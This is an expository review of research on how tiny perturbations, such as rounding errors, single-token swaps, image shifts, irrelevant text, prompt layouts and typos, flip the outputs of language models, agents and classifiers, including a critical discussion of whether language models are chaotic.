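Some tokens affect the final answer far more than others. A model asked for the British head of state will probably name Queen Elizabeth if it writes that the current year is 2021, but King Charles if it writes 2024. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, looked for these "forking tokens" in answers from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. They went through one answer token by token and swapped in each likely alternative. From every swap they generated a batch of new continuations and recorded the final answers.

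Researchers expected most token swaps to change only the wording, but they also found forks, where a swap changes the answer, at unlikely places such as punctuation marks. In one question about films, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely one until the 34th token. After that token, nearly all continuations gave the wrong answer, Mia Sara.

A near-tie between tokens makes a flip likely, but the flip can also be harmless because the answer is already settled. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) follows a single 67,117-character solution by the model OLMo-3.1-32B-Think. The researchers restarted the model 16 times from each of many points in the text and counted how often it reached the correct answer, 588. During the first quarter, while the model was still making and repairing mistakes, the success rate moved between 62% and 100%. Later it stayed at 100%. Six of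 the ten points they picked for high uncertainty about the next token were in this later part, where the options were different wordings of the same thing.

### Whether two runs can rejoin

In an ordinary reply, the changed token stays in the input until the end. Two runs that differ by that token can still reach the same conclusion, and even write some of the same sentences, but each computes its next token from a different history. This makes it harder for them to rejoin than it would be in a process that discards its history.

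Small differences do not always grow when a model paraphrases a sentence and then repeatedly paraphrases its own latest version, with no access to earlier ones. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found that over 15 rounds, each new version came to resemble the one from two rounds earlier, so the text alternated between two forms.

The score for this resemblance is 1 minus the edit distance, roughly the share of characters that have to change to turn one text into the other. The average score was 0.60 for Llama3-70B and 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B. A single direct paraphrase typically has an edit distance of 0.68, or a score of only 0.32.

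The cycles also persisted when Wang and colleagues altered the text. Replacing 5% of it with synonyms after every round lowered the score only from 0.77 to 0.73, though swapping words around lowered it to 0.62. In dynamical systems terms, the two forms are an attractor, and most synonym changes leave the text inside its basin of attraction. But the score compares each text with its own earlier versions, not with an undisturbed copy, so a disturbed run and an undisturbed one could still settle into different cycles. The researchers also kept the most probable of ten candidates in each round, which may make the text more likely to settle.

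*Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (Geng, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to 50 rounds and compared greedy decoding with sampling. With greedy decoding, most sentences soon stopped changing or entered a short cycle. Qwen2.5-7B alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". Two runs started from these two sentences would follow the same cycle, always one round apart.

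A strictly deterministic process must eventually cycle if the texts have a maximum length, because there are only finitely many possible texts, and once one recurs, everything after it repeats too. This happens surprisingly soon. Sampling delayed it, and whole paragraphs then rarely recurred word for word within 50 rounds, although individual sentences often did.

### Controllers that act on their own results

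In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network can learn by trial and error to control a robot. By moving the robot, the network affects its own next input. Its outputs are often continuous numbers, such as the force at each joint, so small differences can grow without crossing a decision threshold. A slightly different force leads to a slightly different position, which leads to a different force at the next step.

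*Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Young and Pugeault, 2024) measured this growth in seven simulated tasks. In one, a controller made a two-legged figure walk. Changing the torso's starting angle by 0.0005 degrees made the runs clearly diverge after about 50 steps and led to different total rewards, even though the controller and the simulator were both deterministic.

They then computed Lyapunov exponents over 1,000 steps for the controller and its surroundings together, using controllers trained with three methods, SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3. When no controller acted, the largest exponent was zero. In the three simplest tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, SAC and TD3 produced negative exponents, so nearby runs came back together, while Dreamer V3 produced small positive ones. In all four tasks with legged figures, every method produced a positive largest exponent,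 but the motion stayed within bounds.

For walking with Dreamer V3, the exponent was 0.16 per step. By the horizon formula, an error of 0.0001 would grow to 1 after ln(10,000)/0.16, or about 57 steps. A controller can still perform well with an exponent this large. When Dreamer V3 only had to keep the figure standing, the exponent was 0.17 and it earned 973 out of 1,000 points. Many different movements keep a figure upright, much as many different texts can contain the same answer.

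In *GIFT*, a later paper, Young and Pugeault (2026) trace the instability partly to the reward. The standard reward for making a humanoid figure walk depends on the height, angle and speed of its torso, so the controller isn't rewarded for correcting a small deviation in an arm. They recorded the best of 128 runs and rewarded the controller for staying close to that run in every measured quantity.

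For controllers trained with SAC, this reduced the largest exponent by a factor of 8 to 56 across six tasks, with little loss of reward. The paper also reports a roughly tenfold reduction for another method, PPO, but its detailed results show a reduction of about threefold at most, and in one task the exponent rose. All the exponents remained positive, so errors still grew, but usually more slowly.

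### Run-to-run variation in language-model agents

An agent is a program in which a language model acts through tools, for example by searching files or running code. The result of each action goes into the next prompt. A changed token can lead to a different command, which returns different information or leaves the files in a different state.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes a case from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with automated tests. Qwen3-32B had to add a feature to the Paginator class. Two runs at temperature 0 produced the same first 93 tokens. At the 94th, one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run then searched a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and failed. The second searched a whole directory, found the right place and succeeded.

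The two phrases mean almost the same thing, but the commands that followed returned different information. One pair of runs can't show that the 94th token decided the outcome, because later flips may have mattered too. Restarting many runs from each branch, as Bigelow and colleagues did with GPT-3.5, would test whether it did.

Bjarnason and colleagues tested 12 combinations of three models, two agent programs and two temperature settings. They ran each combination ten times on all 500 problems, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The scores of the best and worst runs of the same combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Temperature 0 delayed the first difference between runs, from a median of token 5 to token 56 for one model, but it didn't consistently reduce the spread in scores. With one of the agent programs, Qwen3-32B's scores at temperature 0 still ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%.

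Results on individual problems vary more than these overall scores do. At temperature 0, the model Devstral-2 solved 35.4% of the problems in an average run with one agent program, but it solved 60.3% at least once in five attempts. If the scores on 100 tasks vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 10 points, their average has a standard deviation of only 1 point because most of the changes cancel out.

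Three other studies repeated each task five times. *AgentLens* (2026) used coding scenarios, *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026) used tasks with particle-physics software, and *cua-speedrun* (2026) used ordinary tasks on a computer desktop.

| Tasks | Model | Share of results that changed between runs |
|---|---|---|
| 32 coding scenarios | GLM-5.1 | 50% |
| 28 particle-physics tasks | Ten model setups | 17.5% |
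| 50 desktop tasks | GPT-6 Astra | 4% |

In the coding study, the overall score had a standard deviation of just 0.94 on a 100-point scale, even though half of the scenarios passed in some runs and failed in others. The figures in the table combine every source of variation, which can include random sampling, server load and the timing of tools, so they don't measure how much of the variation comes from rounding.

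Much of the contrast between the rows probably comes from how many tasks are borderline for the model. If an agent succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of seeing both a success and a failure in five attempts is

1 − p⁵ − (1 − p)⁵.

If a model has probability p of solving a task, the chance that five independent runs include both a success and a failure is 94% for p = 0.5 but only 5% for p = 0.99. GPT-6 Astra fully solved 42 of the 50 desktop tasks every time, six never, and only two in some runs but not others. The same model might vary much more on harder tasks.

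Models can also differ in stability on the same tasks. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), results varied on 18% of 50 repeated tasks for the most stable model and on 46% for the least stable, a Claude Sonnet model. On a set of 87 tasks, that Claude Sonnet model succeeded at least once on 24 but every time on only 12 of them.

An agent's score on a single task can vary widely between runs. In one expense-reimbursement task from *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another. The researchers chose this case as an illustration, so the gap isn't typical. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which asks agents to make programs faster, reports averages over many tasks. An agent's score on a given task had a standard deviation of 6.9 to 13.2 points over three runs, but its overall score varied by only 0.6 to 3.9 points. The ranking of the eight agents changed little.

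Someone who uses an agent for one job doesn't benefit from this averaging. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve the same program for predicting flight delays. They tested six pairings of an agent program with a model, running each 52 times. The score was the chance that the finished program ranks a late flight above an on-time one, and the starting program scored 0.715.

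Scores from repeated runs of a typical pairing had a standard deviation of 0.0107, more than the spread of 0.0095 between the six pairings' averages. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared pairings using three runs each, the weaker one appeared better 28% to 44% of the time. Retraining from the same finished code changed the score by only about 0.0002, so nearly all the variation came from the agents writing different code.

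## Whether language models are chaotic

Many researchers who study these variations describe language models as chaotic. Whether they are affects how much more precise arithmetic would help. In a chaotic system, errors grow exponentially, so making the arithmetic ten times as precise delays the divergence of two runs by only a fixed number of steps. If flips instead come only from near-ties, the same improvement makes them about ten times rarer.

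### The argument for chaos

Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, make the most detailed case for chaos. Their argument has five steps.

1. Computers round numbers, and the errors depend on the hardware and on the order of additions.
2. In a model's early layers, a tiny error either disappears or grows rapidly.
3. The model therefore responds in three regimes. The smallest perturbations change nothing (the constant regime). Larger ones set off erratic rounding errors (the chaotic regime). Still larger ones produce roughly the response that exact arithmetic would give (the signal-dominated regime).
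4. Near a tie, rounding errors make the choice of token erratic.
5. This explains many failures of systems in which several AI agents work together.

They tested Llama-3.1-8B on 200 prompts and GPT-OSS-20B on 20, mostly in FP32. They perturbed the embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that represent the prompt's tokens inside the model. Then they measured how far the final hidden state moved, which is the last list of numbers before the logits. If f(x) is that state for an embedding x, and ε is the size of a perturbation in the direction v, the measured slope is

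D = ‖f(x + εv) − f(x)‖ / ε.

Changing the input text cannot produce perturbations this small, because changing a token replaces its whole embedding. But rounding errors inside the network can be of comparable size, so the perturbations are a reasonable substitute for hardware noise.

A smooth function is steeper in some directions than in others. For perturbations of size ε = 0.1, the measured slopes varied with direction as the network's Jacobian predicts. At ε = 10⁻¹⁰, the slopes were huge and nearly the same in every direction. Islam and colleagues conclude that at this scale the size of the perturbation matters more than its direction.

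### Huge slopes from tiny steps

As ε increased in very small steps, the average slope between neighboring steps was between 260,000 and 8.8 million, depending on the model and the prompts. The median slope was zero, so most steps changed nothing.

Simple addition can produce the same contrast. Suppose a program adds ε to 1 in FP32 and returns the sum. In exact arithmetic, the slope is 1. In FP32, the result stays at exactly 1 until ε passes about 0.00000006 (half a rounding step), then jumps by 0.00000012. If a tester raises ε in steps of 10⁻¹⁴, almost every measured slope is zero, but the one at the jump is about 12 million. Islam and colleagues explain their own figures the same way, noting that dividing a rare jump by a tiny step gives an enormous slope even if the jump is small.

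The slope of addition still averages about 1 over a long sweep, so addition doesn't reproduce the high average. A network's output can jump back and forth, and the measure counts every jump as positive, so the jumps add up instead of canceling. The high average is therefore good evidence that rounding noise exceeds the real response at this scale. It doesn't mean that the network amplifies errors a million times, because the same jumps in a sweep half as long would double the average.

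The final state changed little in absolute terms, by at most 0.0001 to 0.015. The noise hardly affected which token was ahead. In three of the four combinations of model and prompt set, the average margin and the lowest margin during the sweep were equal to four decimal places. In the fourth, the average was 0.535 nats and the lowest was 0.504.

Islam and colleagues measured how large a perturbation can get before the final state changes at all. The limits they measured run from 1.8 × 10⁻¹¹ to 7.0 × 10⁻¹¹, a factor of about four, which doesn't match the paper's claim of "extreme directional variability spanning four orders of magnitude".

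### A map of a constructed near-tie

For the fourth step of the argument, they mapped the decision boundary at very high magnification. They started from the prompt "The capital of France is", which normally gives one token a clear lead, and altered the embedding until the top two logits were almost equal. Then they varied the embedding in two directions, from −10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁸ in steps of 10⁻¹⁰, and recorded which of the two tokens had the higher logit in each of the grid's roughly 40,000 cells.

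The map had 861 separate regions, and 16.1% of neighboring cells had different winners. A smooth boundary at this magnification would normally look like a single line between two areas. Maps along two other pairs of directions had 866 and 779 regions, with 16.3% and 15.4% of neighbors differing.

This shows that the winner can be erratic at an almost exact tie, but the grid is so fine that there is little real change to detect. In the most sensitive direction, the slope for this prompt is about 615, so one grid step should move the final state by 0.00000006 and the whole width of the map should move it by 0.000012. Neighboring FP32 logits between 16 and 32 are 0.0000019 apart, so rounding presumably decides the winner in most cells. The winners aren't completely random, though, because half of all neighbors would differ if each cell were a separate coin toss.

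Near-ties this close are also rare. The linear rule that Cooper and colleagues found for small margins implies that about one token position in a million is within 0.00001 nats of a tie.

Islam and colleagues call the pattern fractal, but a map at one magnification can't establish that. Repeating the map with several grid steps would give the uncertainty exponent. Repeating it in FP64, which uses 64 bits per number, would show whether the fragments merge into two areas when the rounding gets finer. Islam and colleagues report FP64 results for the slopes but not for the map.

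The researchers ran no experiments with several agents, so they didn't test whether rounding causes failures in multi-agent systems. They cite earlier reports that one such system failed on 23% of tasks and that another gave irreproducible outputs on 31%. In the introduction, they hypothesize that rounding causes a significant share of these failures, and in the discussion they state that it explains them. But multi-agent systems can fail for many other reasons.

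### Noisy below the rounding scale, smooth above it

An experiment in the same paper suggests a less dramatic interpretation. A single measurement of the slope in the most sensitive direction gave more than 900, compared with 615 from the Jacobian. Islam and colleagues then added random perturbations of about 10⁻⁹ and averaged the results. With 100 samples, the estimate settled at about 600, because averaging had removed most of the noise and left the underlying smooth response.

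Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, found a similar division in a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. They perturbed an embedding by various amounts and measured the resulting change in the middle layers. The change was proportional to the size of the perturbation raised to the power 0.993, so doubling the perturbation almost exactly doubled the change. For perturbations below a certain size, the change stayed at a floor that matched the rounding step of FP16.

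*Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (Jones, 2026) compares slopes estimated from small steps with exact derivatives, using FP64. The error of the estimate fell with the square of the step size, as it should for a smooth function, until the step reached about 0.000003. With smaller steps, rounding error dominated and the total error grew again.

These results suggest that a dense model's logits respond smoothly to perturbations above the rounding scale and seemingly at random to those below it. This is an inference from three experiments, none of which tested the idea across ordinary prompts. If it is right, the chaotic regime is the range of perturbation sizes for which rounding noise is larger than the real response. Mixture-of-experts models need a separate test, because their outputs can jump when the router selects a different expert.

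The noise is large enough to matter in everyday use. In BF16, switching to a different GPU typically moves the margin thousands of times farther than any step on the map of the constructed near-tie does.

### A feedback loop that is chaotic

Even if each step is smooth, errors could still grow from one token to the next, and Jones found a type of generation in which they do. Ordinary generation feeds one chosen token back into the model, but some newer methods feed back the average of all token embeddings, weighted by their probabilities. If a model gives "cat" 60% and "dog" 40%, the next input is a point between the two embeddings. A slight change in the logits then always changes the next input slightly, whereas in ordinary generation it either leaves the chosen token the same or replaces it with a different one.

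Jones kept the prompt fixed and fed back only the latest average, so the same rule applies at every step, the values stay within bounds and the loop can run indefinitely, as the usual definition of chaos requires. Jones varied the temperature and the strength of a fixed vector added inside the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B. In one range of settings, 30% of the loops had a positive Lyapunov exponent and no repeating cycle. Jones ran 192 of these loops for 100,000 steps, and 143 never settled into a cycle. Models with up to 72 billion weights could also be chaotic.

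Jones then ran each loop twice in FP64, changing only how the computer grouped the loops into batches. The two runs drifted more than 1% apart in 190 of 192 chaotic loops, at about the time expected from their exponents. In 182 of 192 periodic loops, the runs stayed within 1% of each other for all 1,500 steps. Three of the chaotic loops had exponents of 0.098, 0.196 and 0.437 per step. By the horizon formula, an error of 10⁻¹⁶ would take about 330 steps to reach 1% at the lowest of these rates and about 74 at the highest.

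The text can be predictable even when the numbers behind it are chaotic. In one loop with an exponent of 0.091, the most probable tokens repeated the same seven-token cycle for all 2,000 steps.

The result doesn't carry over to greedy decoding. As the temperature approaches zero, the average approaches the embedding of a single token. The loop then has only finitely many possible states, so it must eventually repeat. Ordinary generation also differs from this loop because its input gets longer with every token.

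### Errors during ordinary generation

Jaca and colleagues argue that ordinary generation also shows signs of chaos. They ran their reasoning model with greedy decoding from slightly different embeddings of the same prompt. In about 90% of pairs, the two runs began with the same tokens, and the distance between their hidden states stayed small or shrank, which gives a negative finite-time exponent. When a token differed, the distance jumped. An exponential curve fitted this pattern poorly, so they instead measured sensitivity by the number of tokens before the first difference.

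This agrees with Chu and colleagues' finding that the error stays level before a flip, and neither result looks like exponential growth. The perturbation stays in the stored numbers without changing the output until a near-tie occurs.

In another test, Jaca and colleagues let the model attend only to a limited number of recent tokens. With a window of intermediate length, the runs never diverged. Once identical tokens had filled the window, the input no longer included the perturbed prompt, so the error was gone. An error in a chaotic system can't disappear this way, because the system's state carries it forward.

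The margins at which runs diverge also suggest that errors do not keep growing. Khan and R found that 39.2% of divergences occurred at exact ties, which made up only 1.5% of all positions. The largest margin at any divergence was 0.375 nats, far below the typical margin. If errors kept growing, they would eventually overturn larger margins too.

Cooper and colleagues' comparison of GPUs allows a rough test of the two explanations. Using FP32 arithmetic instead of BF16 made the typical shift in the margin about 3,500 times smaller. If errors grew exponentially at a rate λ per token, this reduction would delay the first flip by ln(3,500)/λ tokens. For λ = 0.1, close to the lowest rate among Jones's three loops, the delay would be 82 tokens. The first flip in BF16 typically came within about 200 tokens, so most answers longer than a few hundred tokens should still have diverged in FP32.

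If flips come from near-ties, the average wait before the first flip should instead become about 3,500 times as long. In the experiment, almost no answers diverged with FP32 arithmetic. Exponential growth would have to be slower than about 0.8% per token to delay the first flip by even 1,000 tokens. The data don't exclude growth that slow, but near-ties would explain the result without it.

### Exponents measured between layers

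Li, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models*, look for chaos between layers and argue that it is the source of a model's ability to reason. They define a quasi-Lyapunov exponent,

λ = (1/(n − m)) · ln(|δₙ|/|δₘ|),

where δₘ is a very small perturbation at layer m and δₙ is the resulting change at layer n. They call it "quasi" because a model has a limited number of layers and each layer applies a different function.

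They illustrated the measure with the sentence "Cats are animals" in a 40-layer Qwen model. They changed one number in a layer's output and checked whether each number in the next layer changed by more or less than that amount. Earlier layers mostly shrank the change, and later ones mostly enlarged it.

This is weak evidence of chaos, even apart from its reliance on one sentence. Li and colleagues also found that the numbers in the network grow by about 8% per layer after the tenth layer. A perturbation that grows at the same rate has a positive exponent but stays the same size relative to those numbers.

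Stretching also doesn't simply add up across layers, because the next layer may stretch a different direction. In Jones's experiments, the greatest possible stretching in a single step averaged 2.98 nats in chaotic loops and 2.57 in periodic ones, so it barely distinguished them. The chaotic loops' actual exponents had a median of only 0.30. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) found that training makes each layer of the Pythia models stretch perturbations more but makes the stretched directions of consecutive layers less aligned.

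Li and colleagues also zeroed out the 5% of values closest to zero in each layer's output. Accuracy on 11,528 multiple-choice questions fell by more than 20%. But this changes many numbers at every layer, so it measures how well the model works when many of its values are altered. A test of sensitive dependence would make one tiny change at the start and track how it grows.

They define a second exponent for generation but report no measurements of it. The definition has a problem with greedy decoding because it takes the limit as the initial perturbation approaches zero. A small enough perturbation flips no token unless there is an exact tie, so the generated text stays the same and the exponent can't be positive.

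Jones tested whether chaos is related to ordinary performance. Qwen2.5-7B was 7.1 percentage points less accurate on multiplication problems whose prompts produced chaotic loops. The gap disappeared after Jones adjusted for problem difficulty.

### Indeterminism and open-endedness

Karelin, Nakajima and colleagues take a more positive view of chaos in *Indeterminism in Large Language Models*, a letter on artificial life, the study of lifelike behavior in machines. They argue that rounding and an arbitrary order of execution create noise, and that chaotic networks amplify it, making runs unrepeatable. They call such a process "mortal" because no one can restore it exactly once it is over. They think this may help explain the models' surprising abilities and bring them closer to open-endedness, the capacity to keep producing new and more complex behavior.

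The letter gives a philosophical reason for valuing unrepeatable runs. It argues that a program anyone can restart without loss has nothing at stake, and that meaning cannot influence a program's behavior if its starting conditions fix everything it does. Even if this argument holds for living things, rounding errors may not give a program stakes or let meaning influence what it does. The letter relies on earlier studies for the claim of chaotic amplification and contains no new measurements.

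Karelin and colleagues also propose a test: randomness has no constructive role if removing it doesn't affect the system's behavior. Batch-invariant kernels make this test possible, but the letter contains no example of an ability that a model loses when its arithmetic becomes repeatable. Variety doesn't require rounding noise. A program that samples tokens can write many different texts, and it can write each of them again if its arithmetic is repeatable and it uses the same random numbers.

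### Loose and strict uses of the word

There is a reasonable case for using "chaos" loosely. A tiny change can lead to a completely different answer while the text remains fluent, which resembles the mix of sensitivity and boundedness in chaotic systems. Definitions of chaos also vary. Jaca and colleagues use the term this way, with exponents and fractal dimensions serving for comparison rather than as precise values.

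The argument for using "chaotic" more strictly is that the word implies exponential growth of small differences over unlimited time, which a fixed stack of layers can't have. Farid adds that a generating model's state is its whole context, which gets longer with every token, so the model never returns to an earlier state. Farid also writes that no one has measured the growth exponent of ordinary generation, but a table in the same survey lists the divergence of nearby generations as measured. The table cites Jaca and colleagues, who saw runs diverge but couldn't estimate a reliable exponent, and Jones, who measured exponents in a different system.

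Taken literally, the requirement of unlimited time is too strict. A computer running the logistic map can represent only finitely many numbers, so it too must eventually repeat, yet people still call the map chaotic. A more useful test is whether errors grow by a fairly steady factor over many steps. They do in the logistic map and in Jones's chaotic loops. In ordinary greedy generation, errors stay roughly level until a near-tie and then jump within a single token, so "sensitive near ties" describes it more accurately than "chaotic".

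## Small changes in real inputs, from a shifted image to a stray space

Rounding changes a model's scores even when the input stays the same, but it usually moves a margin by only a fraction of a nat. Small changes in real inputs can move it by several nats, even when people would treat the two versions as the same input. For example, a phone might move slightly between two photos of the same scene, or someone might type a question without its accents.

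### Distance to the boundary

Whether a change flips the output depends on its direction as well as its size. In the simplest classifier, with two labels, the margin is a linear function of the input:

m(x) = w · x + b.

Here x is the list of pixel values, w is a list of fixed weights and b is a constant. The expression w · x means multiplying each pixel value by its weight and adding up the products. The classifier picks one label if m is positive and the other if it is negative. The margin changes fastest in the direction of w, its gradient, and the gradient's length ‖w‖ is the change in the margin per unit of distance in that direction. The distance from the photo to the decision boundary is therefore

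|m(x)| / ‖w‖.

A photo with a margin of 2 nats and a gradient of 4 nats per unit is 2/4 = 0.5 units from the boundary. For a neural network, this calculation is an approximation that works well if the gradient stays about the same between the photo and the boundary. With more than two labels, each rival label has its own distance, and the shortest is the distance to the nearest boundary.

Random noise covers this distance inefficiently, because only the part along the gradient changes the margin. Suppose the noise has length 1 and a random direction in d dimensions. The squares of its d components add up to 1, and all directions are equally likely, so each square averages 1/d. The component along the gradient is therefore typically about 1/√d. A color photo of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 pixel values, so this component is typically about 1/388 of the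 noise's length.

In the example, the direct route to the boundary changes a typical pixel value by 0.5/388, or 0.0013 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a third of the smallest step in an ordinary image file. Random noise would need a length of about 194 to move the margin by the same 2 nats. Noise of that length would change a typical pixel value by half the range from black to white, and half the time it would increase the margin instead of reducing it. A classifier can therefore withstand heavy random noise even though a much smaller, deliberately chosen change would flip its output.

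*Induced Numerical Instability* (Wong, Sun and Sinha, 2026) compared deliberately chosen image changes with random noise in four models that describe images or answer questions about them. Both could change each pixel value by up to 6% of its range. The chosen changes lowered one model's captioning score by 59%, from 0.664 to 0.273. Random noise lowered no score by more than 7% (the paper's text gives 5%, but its detailed results include a larger drop). On two sets of questions, however, the chosen changes barely lowered the score of one of the models.

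The researchers designed the changes to increase rounding errors, but rounding seems to explain little of the damage. One model's captioning score on the altered images was 0.906 in both FP32 and BF16, compared with about 1.25 on the original images. More likely, the network itself is very sensitive to changes in the chosen direction.

### One-pixel shifts

Moving a photo by one pixel changes many of its pixel values in a coordinated way, so the 1/√d argument doesn't apply. Everyday changes like this are not random noise, but they aren't chosen to cause a flip either.

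Image classifiers from the 2010s were sensitive to small shifts. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, tested six networks on 1,000 photos from ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled images. When they cropped a square from each photo and moved the crop by one pixel, the top label changed for roughly 5% to 14% of the photos, depending on the network. When they shrank each photo, placed it on a black background and moved it by one pixel, the label changed for up to about 30%. The second test is less natural because few training photos have wide black borders.

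Convolutional networks were supposed to handle shifts well because they check every position in an image for the same small patterns. Moving an object should only change where they detect those patterns. If they then add up their detections over the whole image, the total should stay the same.

But most such networks save computation by keeping only some of the positions. Suppose a detector responds only when an ear is exactly at its center. If the network keeps just the even-numbered positions, it finds an ear at position 10 but misses one at position 11. After many such steps, the network can end up keeping only one position in 60 in each direction. Its response is then guaranteed to stay the same for only one in 3,600 possible shifts (60 × 60).

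Azulay and Weiss also checked whether the flips came only from near-ties, in which case the probability of the top label would barely change. In the black-background test, it changed by an average of about 9 percentage points for one widely used network. If just two labels compete, the probability moves by at most a quarter of the shift in the margin, so a 9-point change requires an average shift of at least 0.36 nats. Shifts of that size can flip photos that are well away from a tie, but the average covers all photos, so it doesn't show the margins of those that flipped. The difference between the two versions of a photo carries no meaning, since people can't see it.

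### The same scene on five phones

The same problem arises in practice when photos come from different cameras. In *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020) used five phones in a dark room to photograph the same series of objects on a computer screen, then classified all the photos with the same network. They called an image unstable if the network classified at least one phone's photo of it correctly and at least one other phone's photo incorrectly.

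Between 14% and 17% of the images were unstable, although the network's accuracy was similar for every phone (59% to 64%). Even two photos taken about a second apart by one untouched phone could get different labels. In one pair, the network called a water bottle a bubble in the first photo but labeled it correctly in the second.

The researchers then tested possible causes separately. Converting the same raw images with two photo programs made 14% of them unstable. Saving them in four file formats made 9.7% unstable, and using three levels of JPEG compression made 7.6% unstable. When five phones classified identical image files, only 0.64% of the results differed, because of how two of the phones decoded JPEG files. No label changed with PNG files, which the phones decoded identically, so rounding differences between the phones' processors did not change any labels in this test.

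Most unstable images had low confidence scores, about equally low for the right and wrong labels, which fits the idea that flips happen near a boundary. But a noticeable group got a very high score with one phone and a low one with another. When there are many labels, a low score also doesn't always mean a small margin. If the top label has 30% and the next has 5%, the margin is still 1.8 nats.

### Irrelevant text next to an image

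Newer models take text and images together, so irrelevant words can also change their answer about a picture. In *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) asked four such models yes-or-no questions about images, with and without an unrelated passage from Wikipedia. Adding the passage changed 2% to 42% of the answers, depending on the model, the questions and how the prompt introduced the text.

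They measured the margin between "yes" and "no", counting it as positive when the model favored "yes". The new margin was close to a linear function of the old one,

m_new ≈ a · m_old + b.

For one model answering questions about which objects a photo contains, a was 0.55 and b was −1.05, so the irrelevant text roughly halved every margin and then moved it about 1 nat towards "no". A "yes" with an original margin of 1.5 nats falls to −0.2 and flips, while one with a margin of 4 nats falls to 1.15 and stays "yes". A "yes" flips if its original margin was below 1.05/0.55, or about 1.9 nats. Only 2.3% of this model's answers changed, which suggests that few had a "yes" margin below that threshold.

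As with rounding, flips were most common at small margins. But the formula for rounding flips assumes that half of all shifts favor the runner-up, and here most of the models shifted towards "no". A "yes" could therefore flip at a margin where a "no" would not. Averaging over many irrelevant passages would not remove this bias.

The highest flip rate also depended on a sentence in the prompt that carries meaning. When the text followed the question without introduction, it changed 4.3% of Qwen2-VL-7B's answers on one benchmark. When the prompt introduced the same text as a caption "possibly related" to the image, it changed 42%, nearly all from "yes" to "no". A person might also hesitate after reading that an unrelated caption may belong to the picture.

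### Prompt formats and answer scoring

Changing a text replaces, adds or removes at least one token, so even the smallest edit is much larger than a rounding error. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) showed that edits with no effect on meaning could change a model's accuracy dramatically. The researchers varied only the layout of prompts, such as capital letters, colons, line breaks and the numbering of options. One version might begin with "Passage:" and another with "PASSAGE" on a line of its own.

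On one task, LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy differed by 76 percentage points between the best and worst prompt layouts. That was an extreme case, and the median gap across 53 tasks, with ten random layouts for each, was 7.5 points. GPT-3.5 had a median gap of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56 over 320 layouts. The layout could also change which model scored higher. If one of two LLaMA-2 models beat the other by at least 2 points with one layout, there was a 14% chance that it would lose by at least 2 points with another.

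*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of this sensitivity comes from the scoring. Many tests compare the probabilities of a few permitted answers, such as the letters A to D, or search the output for an exact phrase. A model that would answer "The correct option is the second one" may be right and still get no credit. If a new layout makes the model phrase its answers differently, the score drops even though the answers are just as good.

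To test this, they ran seven models with 12 prompt templates and scored the same benchmarks in two ways. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy had a standard deviation of 28 percentage points across templates with the usual scoring. When another language model judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. The ranking of models also became much more consistent across templates. Sclar and colleagues mostly scored answers by comparing the probabilities of the permitted options, so the objection also applies to their 76-point figure, although Hua and colleagues didn't rescore those tasks.

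Many individual answers still changed. Human annotators checked the model's answers to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks, with all 12 templates. The model was right with some templates and wrong with others on 27% of the questions overall, and on 48% of the GPQA science questions.

These shares are high partly because each question had 12 chances to produce a disagreement. Two randomly chosen templates disagree on a question with probability 1/6 if only one of the 12 differs from the rest, and 6/11 if the templates split evenly. The 27% figure therefore means that a typical pair disagreed on between 4.5% and 15% of the questions. Rounding may account for some of this, since Rane found that 1.4% of answers switched between right and wrong when the program merely restarted. So the objection explains most of the variation in average accuracy, but a moderate rate of flips on individual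 questions remains. Hua and colleagues did not measure the margins of those questions.

Models also differ in how much a template affects them. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, compared 50 open models and found that sensitivity was lower in larger models, fine-tuned models and dense models, and when prompts contained worked examples. Their measure tracks how combinations of input words affect the model internally. It can change when the output doesn't, so a lower value doesn't necessarily mean fewer flips.

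Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, suggest why rewording a prompt has an effect. They found that language models represent prompts with the same meaning by lists of numbers that are spread apart, though they had expected similar lists, as in smaller networks. The scores of two such prompts can therefore differ a lot, but they don't have to, because the distance between the prompts matters only to the extent that it lies along the gradient. Liu and Chu also found that the template typically affects the logits more than the question does.

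### Missing accents and typing errors

Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, directly tested whether flipped answers had small margins. They took 3,360 French test questions with fixed lists of possible answers, covering seven tasks from mathematics to judging product reviews. They then removed apostrophes, removed accents or added typing errors based on a French keyboard. In the stronger version, removing apostrophes changed about 5% of the words, and the other two edits each changed about 10%.

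They scored answers by probability, the kind of scoring that Hua and colleagues criticize. But every version had the same layout and answer options, so a mismatch between the model's phrasing and the scoring rule should affect the original and edited questions alike.

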